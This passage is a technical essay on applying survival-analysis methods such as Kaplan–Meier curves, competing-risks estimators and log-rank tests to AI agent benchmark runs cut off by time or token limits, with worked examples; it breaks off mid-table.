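The reference article *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* describes an equivalent calculation, due to the statistician Bradley Efron, that shows more clearly how the estimator treats stopped runs. Each run starts with a weight of 1/10. When the evaluator stops a run, its weight is divided equally among the runs that last longer. The three runs stopped at minute 30 have a combined weight of 3/10, which is shared among the three remaining runs, raising the weight of each to 2/10. Four successes with a weight of 1/10 each and two with a weight of 2/10 each add up to 80%. The estimator therefore assumes that stopped runs would have done as well, on average, as the runs that continued.

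The last run was still going at minute 60, so there is no estimate after that. The chance of success by any later time could be anything from 80% to 100%. Kaplan and Meier discuss a sample in which half of the items die within a day and the rest are still alive after 1,000 days. They say the analyst should report 50% survival at 1,000 days rather than claim that 50% will survive for ever. An evaluator whose curve has been flat for hours should be just as careful about concluding that an agent will never solve a task.

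### With one common budget, the answer is the pass rate

Now suppose that every run has the same limit $B$ and that nothing interrupts a run before then. Of $n$ runs, $c$ succeed, at $m$ different times. Because runs leave only by succeeding, the number at risk falls by exactly $d_j$ at each success, so $r_{j+1} = r_j - d_j$. Each factor in the product is then $r_{j+1}/r_j$, and everything cancels except the first denominator and the last numerator:

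$$\hat S(B) = \frac{r_2}{r_1}\cdot\frac{r_3}{r_2}\cdots\frac{r_{m+1}}{r_m} = \frac{r_{m+1}}{r_1} = \frac{n-c}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-\hat S(B) = \frac{c}{n}.$$

One minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate at the budget is the pass rate. Kaplan and Meier point out this cancellation themselves.

This result greatly restricts what the method can do for the many benchmarks that give every run at a task the same limit. Coding timeouts as censored leaves the pass rate at the budget unchanged, however many timeouts there are. The same cancellation works at any earlier time $t$, where the estimate is the share of runs that had succeeded by $t$. An evaluator with a common limit and complete logs can therefore draw the whole curve by counting the runs that had succeeded by each time.

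### What the method can still add

The estimator becomes useful when runs have unequal limits or end early for outside reasons. To see how much it helps, we need a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is Greenwood's formula:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\bigl[\hat S(t)\bigr] = \hat S(t)^2 \sum_{t_j \le t}\frac{d_j}{r_j\,(r_j-d_j)}.$$

Major Greenwood derived a very similar variance formula for life tables before Kaplan and Meier wrote their paper. Without early censoring, the formula reduces to $\hat S(t)[1-\hat S(t)]/n$, the ordinary variance of a proportion, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate is no more precise than the simple proportion when all runs have the same budget.

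In the example, the standard error at 30 minutes is 15.5 percentage points with all ten runs and 21.9 with only the five runs that had the long limit. At 60 minutes the figures are 17.1 and 17.9, so the short runs hardly help. Kaplan and Meier express this as an effective sample size, the number of fully observed items that would give the same variance. At 60 minutes it is about 5.5, so the five short runs together add about as much information as half of one long run. They add so little because the uncertainty at that budget comes mainly from the second half hour, which they don't cover. An evaluator therefore needs some long runs to estimate the chance of success at long budgets.

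Crashes are a better reason to use the method. Suppose that 40 of 100 runs succeed at minute 10, and an outage at the model provider ends 30 of the other 60 at minute 15. Of the 30 that survive the outage, 15 succeed at minute 50 and 15 reach the one-hour limit. Counting the crashed runs as failures gives a success rate of 55%, and deleting them gives 55/70, or 79%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.5$, or 70%. Deleting the crashed runs favours quick successes, because a run that succeeds in ten minutes has little time in which to crash. This makes the estimate too high even though the outage had nothing to do with the agent. Evaluators nonetheless often treat deletion as neutral.

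The curve also gives the median time to success, which is the first time at which $\hat S(t)$ is 0.5 or less. In the ten-run example this is 40 minutes. The area under $\hat S(t)$ up to a budget is the average time a run takes if the evaluator stops it at success or at the limit. This area is 25 minutes for the 30-minute budget and 37 minutes for the 60-minute one. If a user restarts the agent after each failed attempt and the attempts are independent, the expected time to a first success is the area divided by the chance of success. This is 25/0.4, or about 63 minutes, with the 30-minute budget and 37/0.8, or about 46 minutes, with the 60-minute one. The longer limit would therefore take less time per success, which an evaluator could not tell from the pooled pass rate of 60%.

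An evaluator can also get a more precise estimate by assuming a shape for the curve. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard $\lambda$. According to *Introduction to Survival Analysis*, the best estimate of $\lambda$ is then the number of events divided by the total time of all runs, including stopped ones, and its standard error is about $\lambda$ divided by the square root of the number of events. The ten runs have six successes in 310 minutes, so $\hat\lambda$ is 0.019 per minute. The fitted chance of success is 44% by 30 minutes and 69% by 60. The standard error at 60 minutes falls from 17.1 points to 14.8, but the estimate moves by 11 points, and ten runs are too few to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

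With a common budget, the gain at the budget itself is surprisingly small. Dividing the variance of the constant-hazard estimate by the variance of the pass rate gives, in large samples,

$$\frac{S(B)\,[\ln S(B)]^2}{[1-S(B)]^2}.$$

This is 0.96 when half of the runs succeed and 0.81 when 80% succeed, so even an exactly correct model reduces the variance by only 4% in the first case. The gain is much larger at short budgets, where few runs have succeeded yet. For an agent that succeeds in half of its runs by the end, the variance at a quarter of the budget falls by about two thirds.

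A constant hazard also implies that every run eventually succeeds, which is false for an agent that can't do the task. Other simple shapes can fail too. Krüger and colleagues ran a SAT solver on 5,000 variants of each of 53 formulas and found running-time distributions with several separate peaks. To describe them, they needed mixtures of Weibull distributions, whose hazards can rise or fall over time. It makes sense to draw the Kaplan–Meier curve first and check any fitted model against it.

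### When different tasks have different limits

Everything so far assumes that a run's time limit is unrelated to how the run would go. This assumption can fail badly when we pool tasks with different limits. Suppose half of the runs are on tasks with a 30-minute limit, and none of them succeed by then, though half would succeed by minute 60 if allowed to continue. The other runs are on tasks with a 60-minute limit, and half of them succeed in the first 30 minutes but none later. The true chance of success within an hour is 50% for both kinds of task. But the pooled Kaplan–Meier estimate is 25%, because the only runs observed after minute 30 are on tasks where no run succeeds that late.

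Kaplan and Meier warn that their estimate can fall outside the range of the true values in this way. A simpler method, which they call the reduced-sample estimate, uses only the runs whose limit is at least $t$. It gives 50% in this example, but it would be wrong if the tasks with short limits were easier overall. Kaplan and Meier suggest grouping the data by limit and comparing the groups. The recorded times and endings alone aren't enough to detect the problem, because some model with independent censoring will always fit them.

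For a benchmark, the natural remedy is to estimate a curve for each task and then average the curves. This works up to the shortest limit, but going further requires an assumption about the tasks whose runs have all stopped. Kaplan and Meier also show that averages of estimates from very small samples tend to be biased, which is a problem when there are few runs per task. With one run per task, for instance, a run that crashes early leaves its task with no estimate at later times, so the task drops out of the average and the bias towards quick successes returns. Pooling the runs avoids this if crashes are equally likely on all tasks at any given moment.

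### A wrong answer is not an interrupted run

Wrong submissions cause the most common mistake in this kind of analysis. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs with a 60-minute limit: 40 submit a wrong answer at minute 10, 30 succeed at minute 20, and 30 are still going at minute 60. The agent has solved the task in 30 of 100 runs, and we know every run's outcome at the 60-minute budget.

An analyst interested in the time to success might code every other outcome as censored. Then 60 runs are at risk at minute 20 and 30 of them succeed, so $\hat S(20) = 1 - 30/60$, and the estimated chance of success is 50%. Efron's version of the calculation moves the weight of the 40 wrong answers to the 60 runs that were still going. Moving the weight is reasonable for a run that somebody interrupted, but these 40 runs had already failed.

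*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) describes the same mistake in a study of blood cancers among patients with a rare inherited anaemia. One patient was alive without cancer after 509 months, and another had died without it after 522 months. A plain Kaplan–Meier analysis treats both as censored, although only the living patient could still develop cancer. The size of the error depends on how common the competing event is. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) estimates the five-year chance of dying from cardiovascular disease among patients with heart failure as 43.0% when other deaths are censored and 36.8% when they are handled correctly.

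The correct quantity is the cumulative incidence, the probability that a success has happened by time $t$ when wrong submissions can happen first. Satagopan and colleagues calculate it in two steps. They first compute a Kaplan–Meier curve in which every kind of ending counts as an event, which gives the chance that a run is still working. Then, at each time when the event of interest occurs, they multiply the chance of still working just before that time by the share of runs at risk that have the event. The sum of these products is the cumulative incidence. For an ending of type $k$, with $d_{kj}$ such endings at time $t_j$, the formula is

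$$\hat F_k(t) = \sum_{t_j \le t} \hat S(t_{j-1})\,\frac{d_{kj}}{r_j},$$

where $\hat S$ is now the chance of having had no ending of any type, and $\hat S(t_0) = 1$. Shen and Chen (2025), in *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator*, give it in this form as the simplified Aalen–Johansen estimator.

| Minute | Runs at risk | Chance of still working just before | Added to "wrong answer" | Added to "success" |
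|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 × 40/100 = 0.40 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 × 30/60 = 0.30 |

At minute 60, the cumulative incidence is 30% for success and 40% for a wrong answer, and the remaining 30% is the chance that the agent is still working. With the mistaken coding, the chance of success is 50% and the chance of a wrong answer is 40%, which leaves only 10% for timeouts, although 30 of the 100 runs timed out.

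The estimator is named after Aalen and Johansen (1978), in *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations*, who solved a more general problem. They describe each subject as moving between a finite number of states, and write a matrix of estimated transition probabilities for each moment at which somebody moves. Multiplying the matrices in order gives the probabilities for the whole period. With the states "working", "succeeded" and "wrong answer", the example becomes

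$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0&0.4\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.3&0.4\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row of the result holds the chances that a run starting in "working" is still working, has succeeded or has given a wrong answer. With only two states, the product reduces to the Kaplan–Meier estimator. The general form would suit a harness that lets the agent continue after a rejected answer, since "working after one rejection" can be a separate state.

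Aalen and Johansen also allow the stopping rule to depend on the transitions seen so far in any of the runs. An evaluator may therefore stop all remaining runs after the fiftieth success. This does not cover stopping a run because its log suggests it will fail.

When every run has the same budget and none ends early for outside reasons, the Aalen–Johansen estimate at the budget is again the pass rate, so an evaluator could have got the 30% by counting successes. The estimator becomes necessary when some runs also crash. Suppose an outage at minute 15 ends 20 of the 60 runs still working, and 20 of the remaining 40 then succeed at minute 20. The estimate is still $0.60 \times 20/40$, or 30%. Counting crashes as failures gives 20%, and deleting the crashed runs gives 20/80, or 25%. This time deletion makes the agent look worse, because the wrong answers came before the outage and so make up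 a larger share of the runs that are left.

### The question that the 50% answers

The 50% estimates how often the agent would succeed if it could never submit a wrong answer. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, call this kind of quantity the risk "under elimination of competing events". They distinguish it from the risk "without elimination of competing events", which here is the 30%.

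The calculation assumes that the 40 runs with wrong answers would otherwise have done as well as the 60 that kept working, so that 20 of them would have succeeded. The answer is 30% if none of them would have succeeded and 70% if all of them would have. The review *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls this independence assumption untestable, since nobody can observe when a patient who has died of one disease would have died of another. The assumption also seems doubtful for agents, because an agent that submits a wrong answer after ten minutes has probably misunderstood something and might well have kept misunderstanding it.

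Unlike doctors, evaluators can save the environment just before a submission, block the submission and let the agent continue. But the result will depend on what feedback the agent then gets. Telling it that the answer is wrong gives it information that a user without a reliable test could not supply. If it gets no feedback, it may submit the same answer again. "Eliminating wrong answers" could therefore mean several experiments with different success rates, and the 50% isn't the success rate of any particular one. Someone thinking of adding a checker to a harness would learn more by running it on a sample of tasks.

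Censoring competing events is the right way to estimate the hazard of success among runs still in progress, which is the share $d_{kj}/r_j$ in the formula. The mistake is to convert that hazard into a probability of success as if runs could end no other way.

### Confidence intervals

The simplest 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. In the ten-run example, this puts the chance of success by minute 60 between 46% and 114%. To avoid such impossible values, *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* recommends calculating the interval after a log-minus-log transformation, which gives

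$$\hat S(t)^{\exp\{\pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma(t)/[\hat S(t)\ln \hat S(t)]\}},$$

where $\hat\sigma(t)$ is the standard error from Greenwood's formula. The interval for success by minute 60 is then 43% to 99%. Ten runs are very few, but intervals stay wide for longer than people expect. In a trial with 138 male patients that the article uses as an illustration, the estimated five-year survival of 43% has an interval from 34% to 52%.

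These intervals apply to one budget chosen in advance. A region that contains the entire curve with 95% probability has to be wider, and the same article describes two standard ways to construct one.

### Several runs at the same task

Greenwood's formula assumes that runs are independent. This is usually wrong when an agent attempts each benchmark task several times, because runs on the same task share its difficulty.

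In an extreme case, an agent makes five runs at each of 20 tasks, always solves ten of the tasks within the hour and never solves the other ten. Greenwood's formula, with $n = 100$, gives a standard error of 5 points around the success rate of 50%. But the four repeats of each task add no information. If the 20 tasks are a random sample from a larger population, the evaluator has 20 independent observations, and the standard error is 11 points. The 95% interval is then about 28% to 72% instead of 40% to 60%.

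Real agents fall between this case and full independence. For $J$ tasks with $m$ runs each, an average success rate $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of two runs at the same task, the variance of the estimated success rate at a common budget is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Jm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is three times what Greenwood's formula gives. Adding tasks reduces the variance more than adding runs does. At the same correlation, going from five runs per task to infinitely many would reduce the variance by only a sixth, whereas doubling the number of tasks would halve it.

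Greenwood's formula can also overstate the standard error. If the evaluator only wants to know how much the score would vary if the agent attempted these same 20 tasks again, the differences between tasks are no longer a source of error. In the extreme case, the score would be exactly 50% every time, so the correct standard error is zero rather than 5 points. The evaluator has to decide whether the interval is for new tasks or for new runs at the same tasks before calculating it.

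Resampling whole tasks, a form of the bootstrap, is a practical way to get an interval that applies to new tasks. The computer draws $J$ tasks at random with replacement from the $J$ in the benchmark, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn task keeps all its runs, with their times and endings. The computer then recalculates the Kaplan–Meier or Aalen–Johansen curve and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. At each budget, the interval spans the middle 95% of the recalculated values. Because runs at the same task stay together, the method needs no formula for their correlation. Resampling the runs inside each drawn task as well would count the variation between runs twice and make the interval too wide.

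If the question is about new runs of the same tasks, the analyst should keep every task and resample the runs within it. This needs several runs per task, because with only one, every resampled dataset is identical to the original and the interval has zero width. Even with five runs per task, the method underestimates the variance by about a fifth.

Tasks can also resemble each other. A benchmark may contain ten bugs from the same software project, or several versions of one puzzle with different numbers. An agent that understands the project will tend to fix many of its bugs, so the ten tasks are not ten independent observations. The bootstrap should then draw whole families of related tasks. The number of families, rather than the number of tasks or runs, limits how precise the result can be. With only five or six families, the bootstrap is unreliable and tends to give intervals that are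 too narrow, because so few families can't represent the variety of the population they came from.

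## Comparing agents when the budget cuts runs short

Two agents are easy to compare if one's success curve is higher than the other's at every budget. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget at which the evaluator stops the runs.

This happened in *CheckerBench*, where agents had 50 minutes for each task. The table shows the share of its 300 tasks that each of two models, both run in the Hermes Agent harness, had solved by various times. The other columns are calculated from these shares.

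| Minutes | GPT-5.6, solved | Claude Opus 4.8, solved | Hazard ratio so far | GPT-5.6, restricted mean (minutes) | Claude Opus 4.8, restricted mean (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7% | 6.0% | 1.61 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 19.3% | 16.0% | 1.24 | 18.1 | 18.6 |
| 30 | 22.3% | 26.3% | 0.87 | 26.0 | 26.5 |
| 40 | 23.0% | 30.7% | 0.76 | 33.7 | 33.6 |
| 50 | 23.0% | 34.3% | 0.68 | 41.4 | 40.4 |

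If the models had worked at the same pace under shorter limits, GPT-5.6 would have won in Hermes Agent with a 20-minute limit and Claude Opus 4.8 with a 30-minute one. The lead also switched in the other two harnesses, by minute 20 in OpenCode and between minutes 40 and 50 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6's early lead is less certain than Claude's later lead. Across the three harnesses, GPT-5.6 had solved 10.6% of tasks by minute 10 and Claude had solved 7.8%, a difference of about two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. Claude's final lead in Hermes Agent is about three standard errors.

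### Log-rank test, hazard ratio and restricted mean

The log-rank test checks whether two agents have the same hazard of success throughout. Suppose that at some moment agent A has $r_{Aj}$ runs without a success, out of $r_j$ for both agents together. If the hazards are equal, A should get a share $r_{Aj}/r_j$ of the $d_j$ successes that come next. The test adds up the differences between A's actual successes $d_{Aj}$ and this expected number, and divides by the standard deviation of the sum:

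$$Z=\frac{\sum_j\left(d_{Aj}-d_j\,\frac{r_{Aj}}{r_j}\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_j V_j}},\qquad V_j=d_j\,\frac{r_{Aj}}{r_j}\left(1-\frac{r_{Aj}}{r_j}\right)\frac{r_j-d_j}{r_j-1}.$$

If the hazards are equal, $Z$ is approximately standard normal. Over the full 50 minutes in the table, GPT-5.6 has 69 successes, compared with 85.5 expected under equal hazards, so $Z$ is −2.6 and the p-value is 0.009. But if we stop at minute 30, $Z$ is −0.9 and the p-value is 0.38. GPT-5.6 had about 6 more successes than expected in the first 20 minutes and 11 fewer than expected in the next ten, and these differences partly cancel. A log-rank test can therefore miss a real difference when curves cross.

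The hazard ratio is one agent's hazard divided by the other's. Analysts often report a single ratio $\theta$ for the whole period, which assumes that the ratio is constant. If it is, $S_A(t)=S_B(t)^\theta$ and the survival curves cannot cross. In the table's data, the ratio is 1.6 in the first ten minutes, 0.3 in the third ten and zero in the last. The table's single ratios are weighted averages of these values, and they fall from 1.61 to 0.68 as the period gets longer. A single reported ratio therefore depends on the budget as well as on the agents.

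The restricted mean time to success is the area under $S(t)$ up to a chosen time $\tau$, which equals the average of $\min(T,\tau)$. A lower value is better when the event is success, but a higher value is better when the event is failure, as in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, because it is then the average number of steps, up to $\tau$, before the agent goes wrong.

The restricted mean can still be interpreted when the curves cross, but which agent does better depends on $\tau$. At $\tau = 30$ minutes, GPT-5.6 has the lower restricted mean even though Claude has solved more tasks by then, because quick successes save more time. Above about 40 minutes, Claude has the lower restricted mean. Success rates at the deadline are a better comparison for an evaluator who cares only about whether the work is done by then.

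All these calculations treat a run that ended in a rejected submission as one that never succeeds ($T=\infty$). Coding such runs as censored would reward an agent for failing early. Suppose two agents each solve 30 of 100 tasks at minute 20, but one of them had already submitted 40 wrong answers at minute 10. With those 40 runs censored, its hazard at minute 20 is 30/60, compared with 30/100 for the other agent. It would therefore look better in a log-rank test (p = 0.01), although both agents solved the same number of tasks.

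The p-values also assume independent runs. Resampling whole tasks avoids this assumption here too, provided that both agents' runs at a task stay together.

### Four scores and three winners

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) shows that the choice of measure can change which model ranks first. A robot arm controlled by one of four AI models moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, with about 35 trials per model and object. GR00T has the highest success rate at 30 seconds (51%) and the lowest restricted mean time up to 240 seconds. OpenPI has the best speed relative to a human operator, averaged over the four objects, and ACT is the most likely to beat a randomly chosen human time.

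ACT has more very quick successes than GR00T and OpenPI but does worse over the full period, so its early lead is a useful example of crossing curves. GR00T and OpenPI are nearly tied on every measure, and a log-rank test finds no significant difference between them (p = 0.54), so comparing those two shows little about crossing.

Arkhangelskiy recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical gap between two curves, so early and late differences can't cancel each other out. In simulated repeats with 25 trials per model and object, it detected the difference between GR00T and ACT at least 80% of the time. Tests based on the restricted mean, or on success at 30 or 60 seconds, didn't reach that rate even with 30 trials. But the simulation did not include the log-rank test, which also separated these two models in the full data.

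The largest gap between two curves does not give a ranking either. Arkhangelskiy constructs three curves for which this measure favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. The test can therefore show that two agents differ, but the evaluator needs another measure to decide which is better.

### Terminal-Bench with up to 32 times the time

An evaluator can raise the budget to see directly what happens beyond the original limit. Buchanan and colleagues raised limits by up to 32 times on Terminal-Bench, where timeouts are common. Because of the cost, they did this for only a subset of their agents, and they plotted curves for six pairings of model and harness. Five used the Terminus-2 harness, with models that included GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5. The sixth was GLM 5.1 in Claude Code.

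GLM 5.1 solved most of its tasks on much smaller budgets than the others needed. GPT-5.4 also solved a large share but used more tokens. Gemma and the Qwen models kept gaining as the budget rose, then levelled off at a lower share of tasks solved. The ranking also depended on the version of the benchmark. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired faulty tasks, GLM 5.1 solved eight more and overtook GPT-5.4, whose score barely changed.

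These curves show pass@k, so a curve that flattened at 80% would mean that the agent failed every attempt at 20% of the tasks. The success rate of a single run would flatten lower. Few runs still timed out at the largest limit, except those of the small Qwen models, whose plateau is therefore less certain. For the other models, the remaining failures are mostly runs that ended without a correct solution, and extra time under the same set-up would not have changed them.

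The harness gaps described earlier are differences in pass rate from the same experiment. With 32 times the limit, Terminus-2 nearly matched Codex on GPT-5.4 and came within 5 points of it on GPT-5.4 mini.

A constant hazard ratio would describe this comparison badly even if the curves never crossed, because Terminus-2 must have had the higher hazard for part of the extra time to catch up. Buchanan and colleagues recommend setting a minimum budget that lets the reference solution run reliably, then testing how much the results change with more time.

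### Applying a shorter limit to old runs

The effect of a shorter time limit can be worked out from existing logs, but raising the limit costs money. *CheckerBench* applied cut-offs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes to the existing runs of all 21 pairings of model and harness. A run counted as a success at a cut-off only if the agent had finished by then and its work later passed.

The average success rate rose from 7.2% at 10 minutes to 26.1% at 30 and 32.3% at 50. The last ten minutes added only 2.3 points on average, but more for Qwen3.8-Max and HY4-Preview, which tended to finish late.

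This method is valid if the first 20 minutes of a run with a 50-minute limit are like those of a run with a 20-minute limit. That should be true when neither the agent nor the harness uses the limit. But an agent that knows its limit may hurry to meet it. The retrospective figure would then probably be too low, because the agent had no reason to hurry in the original run. It could also be too high, if hurrying leads to careless mistakes. *CheckerBench* warns that its curves describe when agents finished under a 50-minute limit, and that performance under shorter deadlines is untested.

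An agent's result at a shorter budget also depends on the grading rule. If an agent has a correct program at minute 18 but keeps testing it until minute 25, *CheckerBench* gives it no credit at the 20-minute cut-off. A benchmark that grades whatever exists at the limit would pass the agent, so the evaluator needs saved copies of the environment to score shorter budgets there.

As a check, the evaluator can run a small random sample of tasks under the short limit and compare the success rate with the retrospective rate from the old runs. If the two rates agree, the evaluator can use the old runs for the remaining tasks.

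### Never, or just slowly

GPT-5.6's curve in Hermes Agent is flat between 40 and 50 minutes because no run was left that could still succeed. By minute 50, all 300 of its runs had produced a finished program that compiled. Only 80.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's runs had done so. The other 19.7% may have been unfinished, so a longer limit could have raised its success rate from 34.3% to at most 54%.

When many runs are still working, a flat curve is much harder to interpret. Statisticians often describe a plateau with a mixture-cure model, named after patients who are cured and will never relapse:

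$$S(t)=\pi+(1-\pi)\,S_u(t).$$

For agents, a "cured" run is one that would never succeed at any budget. $\pi$ is the share of cured runs, and $S_u(t)$ is the survival function of the rest. As $t$ grows, $S_u(t)$ falls to zero and the success rate approaches $1-\pi$.

Short runs give little information about $\pi$. Suppose half of an agent's runs have a constant hazard and a median time to success of 20 minutes. The other half either never succeed or have a constant hazard and take 100 hours on average. After one hour, the overall success rate is 43.8% if the slow half never succeed and 44.2% if they do. After 100 hours, it would be 50% or 82%. An evaluator with a one-hour limit would need about 40,000 runs before the difference reached two standard errors, and would also have to know the exact curve of the fast half. Software will still return an estimate of $\pi$ from a few hundred runs,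 but that estimate will depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of $S_u(t)$.

Some successes come very late. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that about 8% of the tasks in the institute's suite of narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The institute's cyber range "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 5 million would have seen a success rate of zero and might have concluded that the task was impossible for these models.

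A cap on turns or a timeout can also flatten a curve of success against tokens, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out. An agent limited to 100 short turns, for example, may never use most of a 50-million-token budget. Evaluators should report how many runs were still in progress where the curve flattens, and which limits applied.

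### Penalised running times

Researchers who compare SAT solvers have long had to score runs that hit a time limit. They often use a penalised average running time, or PAR score, which counts each unsolved run as some multiple $q$ of the limit. PAR-2 charges a timeout at a limit of 5,000 seconds as 10,000 seconds, and PAR-10 charges it as 50,000. With a common limit $B$, the score has a simple relation to the restricted mean:

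$$\text{PAR-}q(B)=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i}\min(T_i,B)}_{\text{restricted mean}}+(q-1)\,B\,\hat S(B).$$

PAR-1 is the restricted mean, and a larger $q$ gives more weight to the share of unsolved runs. In the *CheckerBench* example at 30 minutes, changing the penalty changes which agent ranks first. GPT-5.6 has the better PAR-1, at 26.0 minutes against Claude's 26.5, but Claude has the better PAR-2, at 48.6 minutes against 49.3.

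A penalised time is a scoring rule, not an estimate of how long the unsolved runs would have taken. It works well in a competition where everyone accepts the limit and the penalty in advance. For other purposes, reporting the success rate and the restricted mean separately is more informative.

Treating timeouts as censored avoids the arbitrary penalty. Krüger and colleagues used a test designed for censored data to check whether a solver runs faster when it starts with some of the clauses (logical constraints) it learned in an earlier run on the same formula. At least one run timed out for 12 of their 53 formulas. The extra clauses made the solver slower on average for 7 of these 12 formulas, but for only 14 of the 41 without timeouts. Leaving out the formulas with timeouts would have made the extra clauses look more helpful than they were.

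A SAT solver that runs out of time gives no answer, but an agent can also submit a wrong one, so a PAR score for agents needs a rule for wrong submissions. Giving them the same penalty as timeouts is reasonable if neither gets the user any further. If users would act on the wrong answer, it should probably get a larger penalty.

### Evaluations that plot success against tokens or time

Several recent evaluations report whole curves. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task and limits from 5 million to 100 million tokens. They found large gains beyond the usual budgets in cybersecurity, mathematics and command-line work. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, AISI reports that every model plateaued within the usual budget.

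In one condition, the harness told the agent whether each submission was correct and let it continue after a wrong one, up to 999 times. The resulting curve measures how often an agent succeeds when it has a perfect checker. Analysts try to estimate the same thing when they censor wrong submissions, but here they don't have to assume what those runs would have done next. The result doesn't apply to users without such a checker.

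McFadyen and colleagues also ended a run if another model judged three consecutive submissions to be equivalent. This saves tokens on repetitive runs. If those runs then count as unsolved at every larger budget, the rule may cause part of a plateau in the solve rate.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the company Irregular, found that newer models kept gaining at budgets where older ones had nearly stopped. Comparing models at a small budget therefore understates the gap between generations. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of tokens, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens gained about as much as going from 1 to 2 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern for seven models on two cyber ranges, with no plateau at the budgets tested. The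 gains must eventually slow because success can't exceed 100%, but the curves don't show at what budget this will happen.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for many runs to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs with little chance of success. The budget with the lowest cost per success suits someone who wants solved tasks cheaply. It is less suitable for measuring dangerous capabilities, because agents may solve the hardest tasks only with a much larger budget. At AISI's larger limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average, which is affordable for a single run, but the total grows quickly with many tasks and repeats.

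*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) plots the number of challenges that AI and human teams had solved at each moment of two hacking competitions. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges in the first competition. The plots are useful for comparing teams, but they aren't success curves in the sense used here because they measure time from the start of the competition. A late success may mean only that the team began that challenge late.

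None of these studies of cyber tasks and token budgets describes using a Kaplan–Meier or similar estimator for its curves. AISI mentions "token-censored success rates", but fits them with a form of logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. For most of the curves, leaving out the estimator makes no difference, because when every run has the same budget and nothing else interrupts it, the simple share of successes equals the Kaplan–Meier estimate. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses Kaplan–Meier curves, but they also match the simple shares because every run gets the same 20 steps.

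The estimator matters more for *PhAIL*, where a robot moves several objects in one trial and the clock restarts after each, so the last unfinished attempt can be cut off after any length of time. Arkhangelskiy treats that attempt as censored and sets $T=\infty$ for lost objects and safety stops. However, a robot that has been slow with the earlier objects has less time left for the last one. Early cut-offs will therefore come disproportionately from slow trials, and the pooled curve will probably be somewhat too optimistic.

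## Selection bias in rates computed on only some runs

Evaluators often compute a figure on only some of an agent's runs, such as the accuracy of the runs that finished or the average time of the runs that succeeded. Choosing runs by what happened during them causes selection bias, because whether a run finishes, crashes or lasts a long time usually depends on how hard the task was and how well the agent was doing. Evaluators can safely choose runs by something fixed beforehand, such as the programming language of the task.

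| Reported figure | What it conditions on | Which way it errs | What to report instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy among completed runs | The agent finished within the budget | Too high as a success rate | Successes as a share of all runs, with the share of timeouts |
| Average time of successes | Success came before the limit | Too short | Success rate and restricted mean time |
| Success rate without crashed runs | No crash came before the end | Too high if successes are quicker than failures, too low if they are slower | Cumulative incidence, with unrelated crashes censored |
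| Success or failure rate at step n | The run lasted until step n | Either way, because the mix of tasks changes | Rates within each task |

### Runs that finished and runs that succeeded

In *CheckerBench*, a run can pass only if the agent leaves a program that compiles. Qwen3.8-Max in the Hermes Agent harness did so in 44.0% of its runs and passed in 25.0%. Its pass rate among runs with a compiling program is therefore 57%, the highest of all 21 pairings of model and harness, but it ranks 16th over all runs. GPT-5.6 in the same harness always left a compiling program and passed in 23.0% of its runs. The two pass rates differ by only two percentage points over all runs, but Qwen3.8-Max's is more than twice as high when only runs with a compiling program are counted.

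Accuracy among completed runs can't be lower than the success rate within the budget, because it removes failures from the denominator and keeps every success. It is still the right figure for a user who sees only finished work and must decide whether to trust it. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent announced success in 331 of 361 runs and was right in 267 of those 331, or 81%.

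The average time of successful runs is harder to defend. Suppose that an agent's time to success is exponential with a mean of $\mu$ minutes, so its hazard is constant, and the evaluator stops every run at $B$ minutes. Then

$$\Pr(T\le B)=1-e^{-B/\mu},\qquad E[T\mid T\le B]=\mu-\frac{B\,e^{-B/\mu}}{1-e^{-B/\mu}}.$$

With a mean completion time of 60 minutes and a limit of 30, 39% of the agent's runs succeed, and the successful runs take 13.8 minutes on average. The table compares this agent with a faster and a slower one under the same limit.

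| True mean time to success | Runs that succeed | Average time of successes | Average running time of all runs | Total running time divided by successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
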